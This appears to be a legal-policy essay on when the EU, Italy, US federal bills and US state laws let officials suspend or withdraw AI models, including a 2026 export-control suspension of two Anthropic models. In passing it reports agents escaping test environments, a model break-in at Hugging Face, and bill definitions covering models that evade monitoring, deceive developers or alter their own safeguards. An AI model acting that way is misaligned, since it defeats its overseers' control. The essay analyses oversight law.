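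An evaluation can support a request for mitigation if it produces "serious and substantiated concern". On an ordinary reading, "serious" refers to the importance of the risk and "substantiated" to the evidence for it. The phrase probably requires more than a reason to suspect, since the evaluation comes after the suspicion, but it does not require officials to show that harm is more likely than not. It therefore suits probabilistic harm better than the ordinary American civil standard would if that standard were applied to the harm itself. But because the phrase combines the risk threshold with the standard of proof, an official could let the enormous size of a feared harm make up for thin evidence.

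### Commitments, fines and the courts

Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, a company might promise to limit access to a model's hacking capability to vetted security firms. This would restrict the model without the Commission having to prove that the restriction was necessary. A provider has good reason to make such an offer if it might otherwise face withdrawal on uncertain grounds.

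Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A very profitable company might still prefer to pay a fine rather than comply. The article's list of powers includes only fines, but its explanation of how to set amounts also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally accumulate until a company obeys. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could impose a daily penalty like the one in the Lieu and Moran bill.

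Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The procedural regulation gives the provider at least 21 days and 50 pages for this response, not counting annexes. The provider can see the documents the Commission relied on, with confidential passages removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more.

These protections apply to the procedure for fines. Article 93 does not guarantee a hearing before the Commission requests a withdrawal, and the dialogue is optional. The provider probably still has a right to be heard, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone that right before an EU body takes an individual measure against them. That right would not necessarily include the 21 days or access to the same documents.

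Court review is also clearer for fines than for withdrawals. The EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act. To challenge a withdrawal, a provider would have to use the general action for annulment in the EU treaties, in which judges can decide whether a measure is lawful but cannot replace it with another. The Commission might object that its request is not a decision that anyone can challenge, though the threat of a fine weakens that objection. Suing does not automatically pause the measure, so the provider would also need to ask the court to suspend it.

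### A faster power in the procedural rules

The procedural regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, and these expressly include preventing a model from being made available. The Commission may order them only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if there is a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation.

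This design is more precise than Article 93(1)(c). The Commission has to identify both a danger and a breach, so it could not act against a harmless model because its provider filed a form late, or against a model that seems dangerous if its provider appears to have followed every rule. The standard of proof is low, but that is easier to defend for an interim measure than for a permanent one.

The rule would be especially useful for models whose weights a provider intends to publish, because the Commission could act before anyone downloaded them. Article 55 obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a missing or careless assessment could support a finding of the required breach before the model had harmed anyone. This resembles the American rule for withdrawing drugs whose safety is no longer shown.

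A provider could challenge the rule itself. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. An order to keep a model off the market looks more like a new power than a procedural arrangement, and the regulation's recitals do not explain it. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft regulation as creating no new substantive obligations.

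The Commission could reply that Article 93 already gives it the power to restrict models, and that it has only specified how to use that power in urgent cases. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the regulation cites the articles on evaluations and fines as its legal basis, not Article 93. The rule also sets no maximum duration for an interim measure and applies only before fine proceedings open.

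### AI systems, including those that follow the rules

The Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a product built on a model, such as software that screens job applications. National market surveillance authorities, which also police other products, supervise most systems.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, requires a national authority to evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. EU product law defines such a risk as a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in the product's expected use. If the authority finds that the system does not comply, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

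If the operator does not act adequately, the authority restricts the system on its national market or removes it. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

*Article 82* of the EU AI Act covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or another public interest. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses such as recruitment. The national authority must require the operator to take measures so that the system "no longer presents that risk", and the European Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. The article does not mention withdrawal, but that might be the only effective measure in an extreme case.

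Article 82 covers cases where a company obeys every rule but still sells something dangerous, which a closed list of violations would miss. The article has had little practical effect so far. The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

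The Act also distinguishes withdrawal from recall, but Article 3 defines both terms only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall returns it to the provider or disables it for those already using it. A provider could withdraw and recall a hosted model, but could not fully recall one that people had downloaded.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

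The Commission has begun by asking questions. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, just before the Commission's powers took effect, an official described the plan as "constructive dialogue". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had signed a letter urging firmer action, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

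The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

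On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that had escaped test environments. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported. The companies had filed incident reports, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said these were incomplete. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A withdrawal trigger that depends on reported incidents would have the same gaps.

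The incidents also raise doubts about whether the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the Act does not cover testing but applies once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. This is sensible, but the Act's text does not clearly support it, because an escape is different from supplying a model commercially.

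PPC Land reported that full enforcement against models on the market before August 2025 begins only in August 2027.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93. Punto Informatico calls the Commission's inquiry into the two companies an investigation, but describes only requests for information. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (9 November 2026), Virkkunen said that such requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. The Commission probably had not asked for a withdrawal by then. A confidential request for a milder measure is harder to rule out, because Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish its requests.

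### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European authorities had already stopped AI services under laws other than the AI Act, without proving that a model was dangerous. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for collecting the data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check, and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

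In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot. It had asked them what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly insufficient.

The Garante could act quickly because much of its evidence was already available. An official can read a privacy notice or try to open an account without giving an age, and does not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI also had specific faults to correct, so it was fairly clear how the order could end. But the Garante could not have issued the same order against a model that had faultless privacy practices but could help someone build a weapon. ChatGPT's return did not show that the model was safe, because the Garante had examined how OpenAI handled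 data and not what its model could do.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services also require a violation before suspension. Regulators may order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

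## Triggers in American bills and state laws

Congress has not passed a law on when the government may take an AI model off the market. Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation. Two House bills from 23 July 2026 would set different triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act lists events and would let an official act once one of them has happened. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has a single ground, a sufficiently grave risk, and would let an official act before the harm happens.

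### The AI Kill Switch Act's list of past events

Press accounts make the AI Kill Switch Act sound like a law about risk. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the targets as models that "pose serious risks". Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes them as models that the government "deems too dangerous".

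The text Lieu introduced in the U.S. House is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security can act only after one of four kinds of incident: interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that causes many deaths or heavy damage, concealment from monitoring, or loss of control.

The journalists may have been thinking of the bill's rules on shutdown tools, which do mention risk. These rules would require a company to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies "as posing a risk" of a covered incident, but would not require the company to actually suspend it.

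Loss of control, meaning the pursuit of an unintended goal, is the widest of the four grounds. The bill's examples, none of which has to cause damage, are systems that disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting, alter their safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring mechanism or get unauthorised access to their own weights.

An aggressive official could stretch this ground to cover some misuse by humans. If a customer tricked a hosted model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the model would have acted against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting and served a goal the developer never intended. On that reading, a single bypass of the model's safeguards would be a covered incident even if nobody was hurt. A court might well disagree, since "loss of control" suggests a system acting on its own rather than following a user's harmful instructions. The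 official would also need evidence that a real user had bypassed the safeguards, because the bill excludes incidents during testing.

The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which is an awkward test for a measure meant to prevent future harm. If a model hid its actions from a monitoring program for an hour and the developer then repaired the fault, the incident would no longer be very immediate, but the fault might return in the next version. The bill does not specify how the Secretary should weigh that possibility, the maximum length of an order, or the conditions for lifting one.

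The fine of up to $20 million a day would apply only to disobeying an order. Other violations, such as failing to report an incident, could cost a company up to $2 million a day. The Secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was, how far the company was to blame, and whether it tried to comply or disclosed the violation itself. A company that corrected a minor violation within 30 days of discovering it would not have broken the law.

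The Secretary must report the determination to Congress, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. Without them, the company would find it harder to ask for reconsideration or to petition the appeals court.

### The FRONTIER Act's single ground

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model after finding that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The meaning of that phrase depends on two further definitions.

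An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- help with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available
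- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

People normally call a risk imminent when the harm is about to happen, but the bill's first definition requires only that the *risk* be present or impending. A model that could help a group develop a pathogen over three years poses a present risk, even though the harm would be years away. Read literally, the definition therefore extends the emergency power to any catastrophic risk that already exists.

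A developer would argue for a narrower reading, pointing out that the section is about emergencies and that Congress must have meant something by "imminent". Courts sometimes use a term's ordinary meaning to interpret an unclear definition. But the narrow reading would make the law much less useful when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because the government's last good chance to act may then come long before any attack.

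The words "foreseeable and material" set the required probability without giving a number. The bill sets a minimum size for the feared harm but does not direct the Secretary to weigh that size against its probability. Suppose one model has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 0.1% yearly chance of contributing to one that kills 100,000. Expected deaths per year are 0.6 for the first and 100 for the second. If "material" means "not too unlikely", the Secretary could be allowed to suspend the first model but not the second.

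The bill handles this better in its audit provisions. They would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. The emergency ground does not require this weighing. A court might read some of it into the word "material", but the drafters spelled it out only for the auditors.

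### What counts as added risk

The bill also contains a test of marginal risk. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model). Under this exclusion, a developer could defend its model by showing that a textbook or journal article contains substantially similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it.

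If rival models counted in deciding whether to restrict a model, each developer could excuse a dangerous capability by citing the last company to release one, and nobody would be responsible for the first step. That is a good reason to leave them out, but suspending one of five equally capable models does little for public safety while the other four stay available, and it punishes one company for a danger that they all create.

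The bill may not settle whether rival models count as a public source, because the first route to harm requires help "that is not publicly available" and does not rule them out. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws. That defence would fail under the exclusion but might succeed under the first route.

### From a provisional order to a court

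The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act in two steps. The first, a provisional order, requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the risk is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain the urgency in writing. The order lasts at most 45 days.

To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must make a full written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. This requirement would make it harder for an official to invent a test for one disliked company, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

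The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts are materially different. This rule addresses the *Santosky* majority's concern that the state could keep trying until it won. The protection is weaker for final orders, which the Secretary may renew any number of times.

A developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order", but the bill does not define adequate evidence. Federal contracting rules have long used the phrase as the standard for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the standard would be closer to reasonable suspicion than to preponderance of the evidence. The hearing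 officer would work for, or be chosen by, the official who issued the order.

Under this bill, courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary suspended a model for 44 days and then let the order lapse, no court would decide whether the evidence was sufficient. The June order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length under this bill would end without ordinary court review.

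After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In practice a judge asks whether the official considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, without deciding whether the risk was real. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

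The bill is broader than the AI Kill Switch Act in some respects. An order can cover development and internal use, so the Secretary could act before a developer published a model's weights. The order automatically applies to modified versions of the model and to later models that a developer trains largely on its outputs. It can also bind any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. But an order could not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was acting independently of the developer.

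Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to block any attempt to do so by other means. This protection depends on the reason the government gives, so an agency that restricted a model under export law, citing military use by a foreign country, might argue that it was acting on a different ground.

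### Incidents that lead only to reports

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, compared with 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

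None of these incidents alone permits an order. The Secretary would still have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, although an incident could be good evidence of one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four require no harm, and objects that the government "can see a lot, but still only act on large events". This is right about the size of the harm, since a model that seemed likely to kill 20 people would fall below the threshold. But the Secretary could act before a large event happened, if there was evidence that one was a material risk.

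Using separate triggers for incident reports and shutdown orders makes sense. If a company knew that reporting an incident would automatically expose its main product to a shutdown, it would have a strong reason to interpret "loss of control" narrowly. But under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same covered incident triggers both the duty to report and the power to shut the system down.

### The Hugging Face break-in under both bills

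The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a useful test of both bills because it began as an exercise but reached a real company's computers. When Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced the FRONTIER Act, co-sponsor Rep. Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its test environment as a reason for the bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. A break-in at another company does not take place in a controlled environment, so the later part of the episode was not red-teaming under this definition.

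OpenAI could fall back on the words "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. It could argue that the models were still working on the test they had been given, and that "other" must include tests that lack one of the features of red-teaming, such as a controlled environment. On this view, the wording covers what the models were doing regardless of where they had got to.

The government would have the stronger argument. The exclusion appears to be meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely, which is no longer happening once the behaviour affects outsiders who never agreed to take part. If the exclusion applied wherever a model acted, a developer could avoid the law by calling every trial deployment a structured test. A court would probably decide that the break-in was not part of testing, but the wording leaves real room to argue otherwise. The drafters probably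 did not have the incident in mind, because the text has a drafting date of 13 July and the reposted news report puts OpenAI's disclosure only days before the bill was introduced on 23 July.

The Secretary would still have to show that the break-in met one of the four grounds. There is no sign that it killed anyone or did $100 million of damage. A finding of concealment or interference with a shutdown would depend on what the models' logs contained. Loss of control is the most promising ground, because leaving a test environment looks like disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting. OpenAI could reply that it had set the goal itself and that the models had only pursued it by unexpected means. That reply would be weak if the instructions confined the models to the test environment, but a finding can depend heavily on whether an official describes the goal broadly or narrowly.

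The bill's coverage could also be disputed. It applies to companies that make "such technology" available to third parties, so a developer might argue that it does not cover an experimental model used only by its own staff. That would be unfortunate, since models that escape from tests are often unreleased.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these difficulties because its emergency ground has no exclusion for testing and covers development and internal use. The break-in shows that a model can carry out a cyberattack and evade control, which are two of the listed routes to harm. But the Secretary would also need evidence that a future incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. One intrusion into a technology company does not establish this, although it might if the same models could also get into hospitals or power stations.

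OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in as a loss of control. The list's item on deception has an exclusion for testing, but it covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The exclusion would not cover a model that deceived its developer during a test of hacking skill, because that test was not designed to elicit deception. The AI Kill Switch Act would be clearer if it used similar wording. After the report, the Commerce Department could have required OpenAI to obtain a new assessment from an auditor if the company was large enough.

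### A dangerous capability that has harmed nobody

In a hypothetical case, an obedient model has never misbehaved, but tests suggest that it could guide someone with modest training through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. Nobody has tried to use it for this.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary no power over this model, because none of the events it lists has happened and all the evidence comes from testing that the bill excludes. That might change after an attack that killed at least ten people. The deaths would meet the second ground, and the developer could hardly be said to have intended its model to help. The Secretary could then shut the model down, but not in time to prevent those deaths.

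The FRONTIER Act was plainly written with such a model in mind. The Secretary would have to find that the help was not publicly available, that it could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and that the risk was foreseeable and material. Tests can provide fairly direct evidence of the first finding. The other two depend on guesses about how many people want such a weapon, how many of them would get past the remaining practical obstacles, and how often they would be caught.

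Two careful officials could accept the same test results and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk was material. Either conclusion would stand under the bill, because the hearing has a low standard of evidence and the courts would review the decision deferentially. The bill is therefore much better than the AI Kill Switch Act at preventing missed withdrawals, but it would allow more wrongful ones. The 45- and 90-day limits reduce the harm from those, since a mistaken order ends unless the Secretary can justify it again.

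The Secretary might also never hear about the model. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an auditor. A smaller developer would publish its own risk assessments when it released the model, so any warning would depend on the developer doing those assessments honestly and competently.

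### What the companies proposed

Anthropic has proposed that a judge decide whether to block an AI model. It published a policy framework in June 2026 and later turned it into a draft bill, which it shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable risk that it would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

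This ground resembles the FRONTIER Act's, but it lists fewer dangers and requires more clearly that the harm be close. The important difference is that Anthropic's draft makes the government persuade a judge first, so a neutral person weighs the competing test results before anyone loses access. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government suspends the model and a court may examine the decision weeks later. The drawbacks of going to a judge first are delay and judges' limited knowledge of AI. But judges grant urgent orders within hours in other kinds of case, so the delay need not be long.

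Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because the government had suspended the company's models in June without asking a judge. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents at AI companies had caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. That would not defeat a request under the draft, because the ground for a request is risk, and no earlier disaster is required.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which appears to be OpenAI's blueprint from June. The framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to evaluate each new model before release. CAISI could delay a release but not block it, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute objected that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI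 had the staff and tools to keep up.

An evaluation has some value even without a power to block the model's release. A developer that released a model after a damning report would find it hard to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. The threat of liability deters a developer only if victims can sue successfully and the developer can afford to pay, which is doubtful after a catastrophe.

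### State laws and the phrase "unreasonable risk"

California's SB 53, the first major state law on frontier models, does not allow the state to withdraw a model. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek fines from those that fail to. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, works much the same way. Illinois's SB 315 seems similar, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups all three as frontier-safety statutes that the FRONTIER Act would override on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Such laws can give officials evidence for a withdrawal, but they do not authorise one.

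In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which did not become law. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, so a judge could in effect have kept a model off the market before it hurt anyone.

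Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He did not reject the idea of acting before a catastrophe, but SB 53, which California passed in 2025, did not ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

In New York, too, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law. Both states' laws ended up with duties that a company can check off, such as publishing a document or filing a report.

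Developers had some reason to dislike the phrase, which gives little advance notice of how much testing is enough. A company would have had to judge its own model before release, knowing that a court might second-guess that judgment after a disaster, when almost any risk looks unreasonable.

An "unreasonable risk" standard has an advantage over the FRONTIER Act's "material risk". In American accident law, judges have long decided whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing its probability and severity against the benefits of the activity and the cost of precautions. That approach would take into account a small chance of an enormous loss and let a very useful model carry somewhat more risk than one of little use. The FRONTIER Act's instructions to auditors follow much the same reasoning without using the word "unreasonable".

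The states could try again even if the FRONTIER Act passed. The July text bars them from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. A plain ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk falls into none of these categories, although requiring a certificate before release would count as outside auditing. The section that makes the Secretary's power exclusive applies only to federal officials. A company would probably argue that a state ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and it might win, but the bill does not clearly preempt one.

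The proposals and laws compare as follows.

| Measure | Ground | Proof | Remedy | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Any one of four past events | The Secretary determines that it occurred; no stated standard | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown, with no time limit | Reconsideration by the Secretary; federal appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Agency hearing; district court only after a final order |
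| Anthropic's draft bill | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from three sources | The Commerce Department must persuade a judge | Court order halting release or use | A judge decides before the order |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The attorney general must prove a violation in court | Injunction, damages and fines | Ordinary appeals |
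| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | None for withdrawal | Proof that a developer broke a duty to publish or report | Fines | Ordinary court proceedings |

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). There is no sign that the AI Kill Switch Act has advanced either. Bills expire if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

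Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in November. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so a state with its own withdrawal power would have a better chance of keeping it. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns emergency orders, but the full text was not yet public on 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

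A competing House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would also create an emergency power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the final bill uses those words, the power might not cover a model that obeys requests for help with biological weapons, because a danger that takes months of laboratory work to hurt anyone might not count as "immediate". The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

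The Senate has been slower to produce a bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. No such bill had become law by December.

Other members of Congress want to avoid judging models one at a time. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced bills in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal department was ready to regulate it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. During the pause, an official would only have to prove how much computing power a developer had used. That is easy to do, and the rule would miss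 few dangerous models, but it would also stop many harmless ones.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, but has not yet introduced a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that developers of high-risk systems would have to demonstrate the systems' safety in government testing facilities and get federal approval before release. A model with inconclusive test results would stay off the market under her proposal, but would stay available under the emergency powers in the two July bills.

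Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also moved towards supporting checks before release. He called for independent safety testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe in an outline published on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. "Unsafe" could cover much more than the near-term catastrophes in his company's draft bill, depending on who decides and what they have to prove.

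## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government first forced a commercial AI model off the market in June 2026, before either of the July bills existed. The Commerce Department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology out of the wrong foreign hands. The rule it cited permits action when there is an "unacceptable risk" of certain foreign military uses, but it doesn't define how dangerous an AI model must be.

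### From launch to return

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

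Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter on Friday 12 June, and Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a request every minute. The requests stopped working at 9:59 p.m.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Letting in one foreign user could have led to the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that Lutnick threatened, while shutting out every American broke no export rule. A provider that cannot check whom a restriction covers is therefore likely to suspend the model for everyone.

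The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in talks with the company and its promise to work with the government on future releases. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

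Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the models, because Commerce could approve a short list of organisations but not every member of the public. It also suggests that restricting Mythos 5 to vetted users might have been enough from the start, since Anthropic had never offered it to the public.

### What an "is informed" letter does

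An "is informed" letter privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. It takes effect without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. Anthropic's letter covered every foreign national, whereas the earlier letters usually concerned specific buyers.

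The letter imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban, so Anthropic could apply for permission, but in practice it had to change the government's mind. Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the export regulations. Applications under that section face a "presumption of denial", according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers the regulations. The letter had no end date. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

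Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to a "military-intelligence end use" or reach a military-intelligence "end user" linked to certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The end users are essentially the intelligence branches of those countries' armed forces. An end use means developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on certain military items in support of one of those branches.

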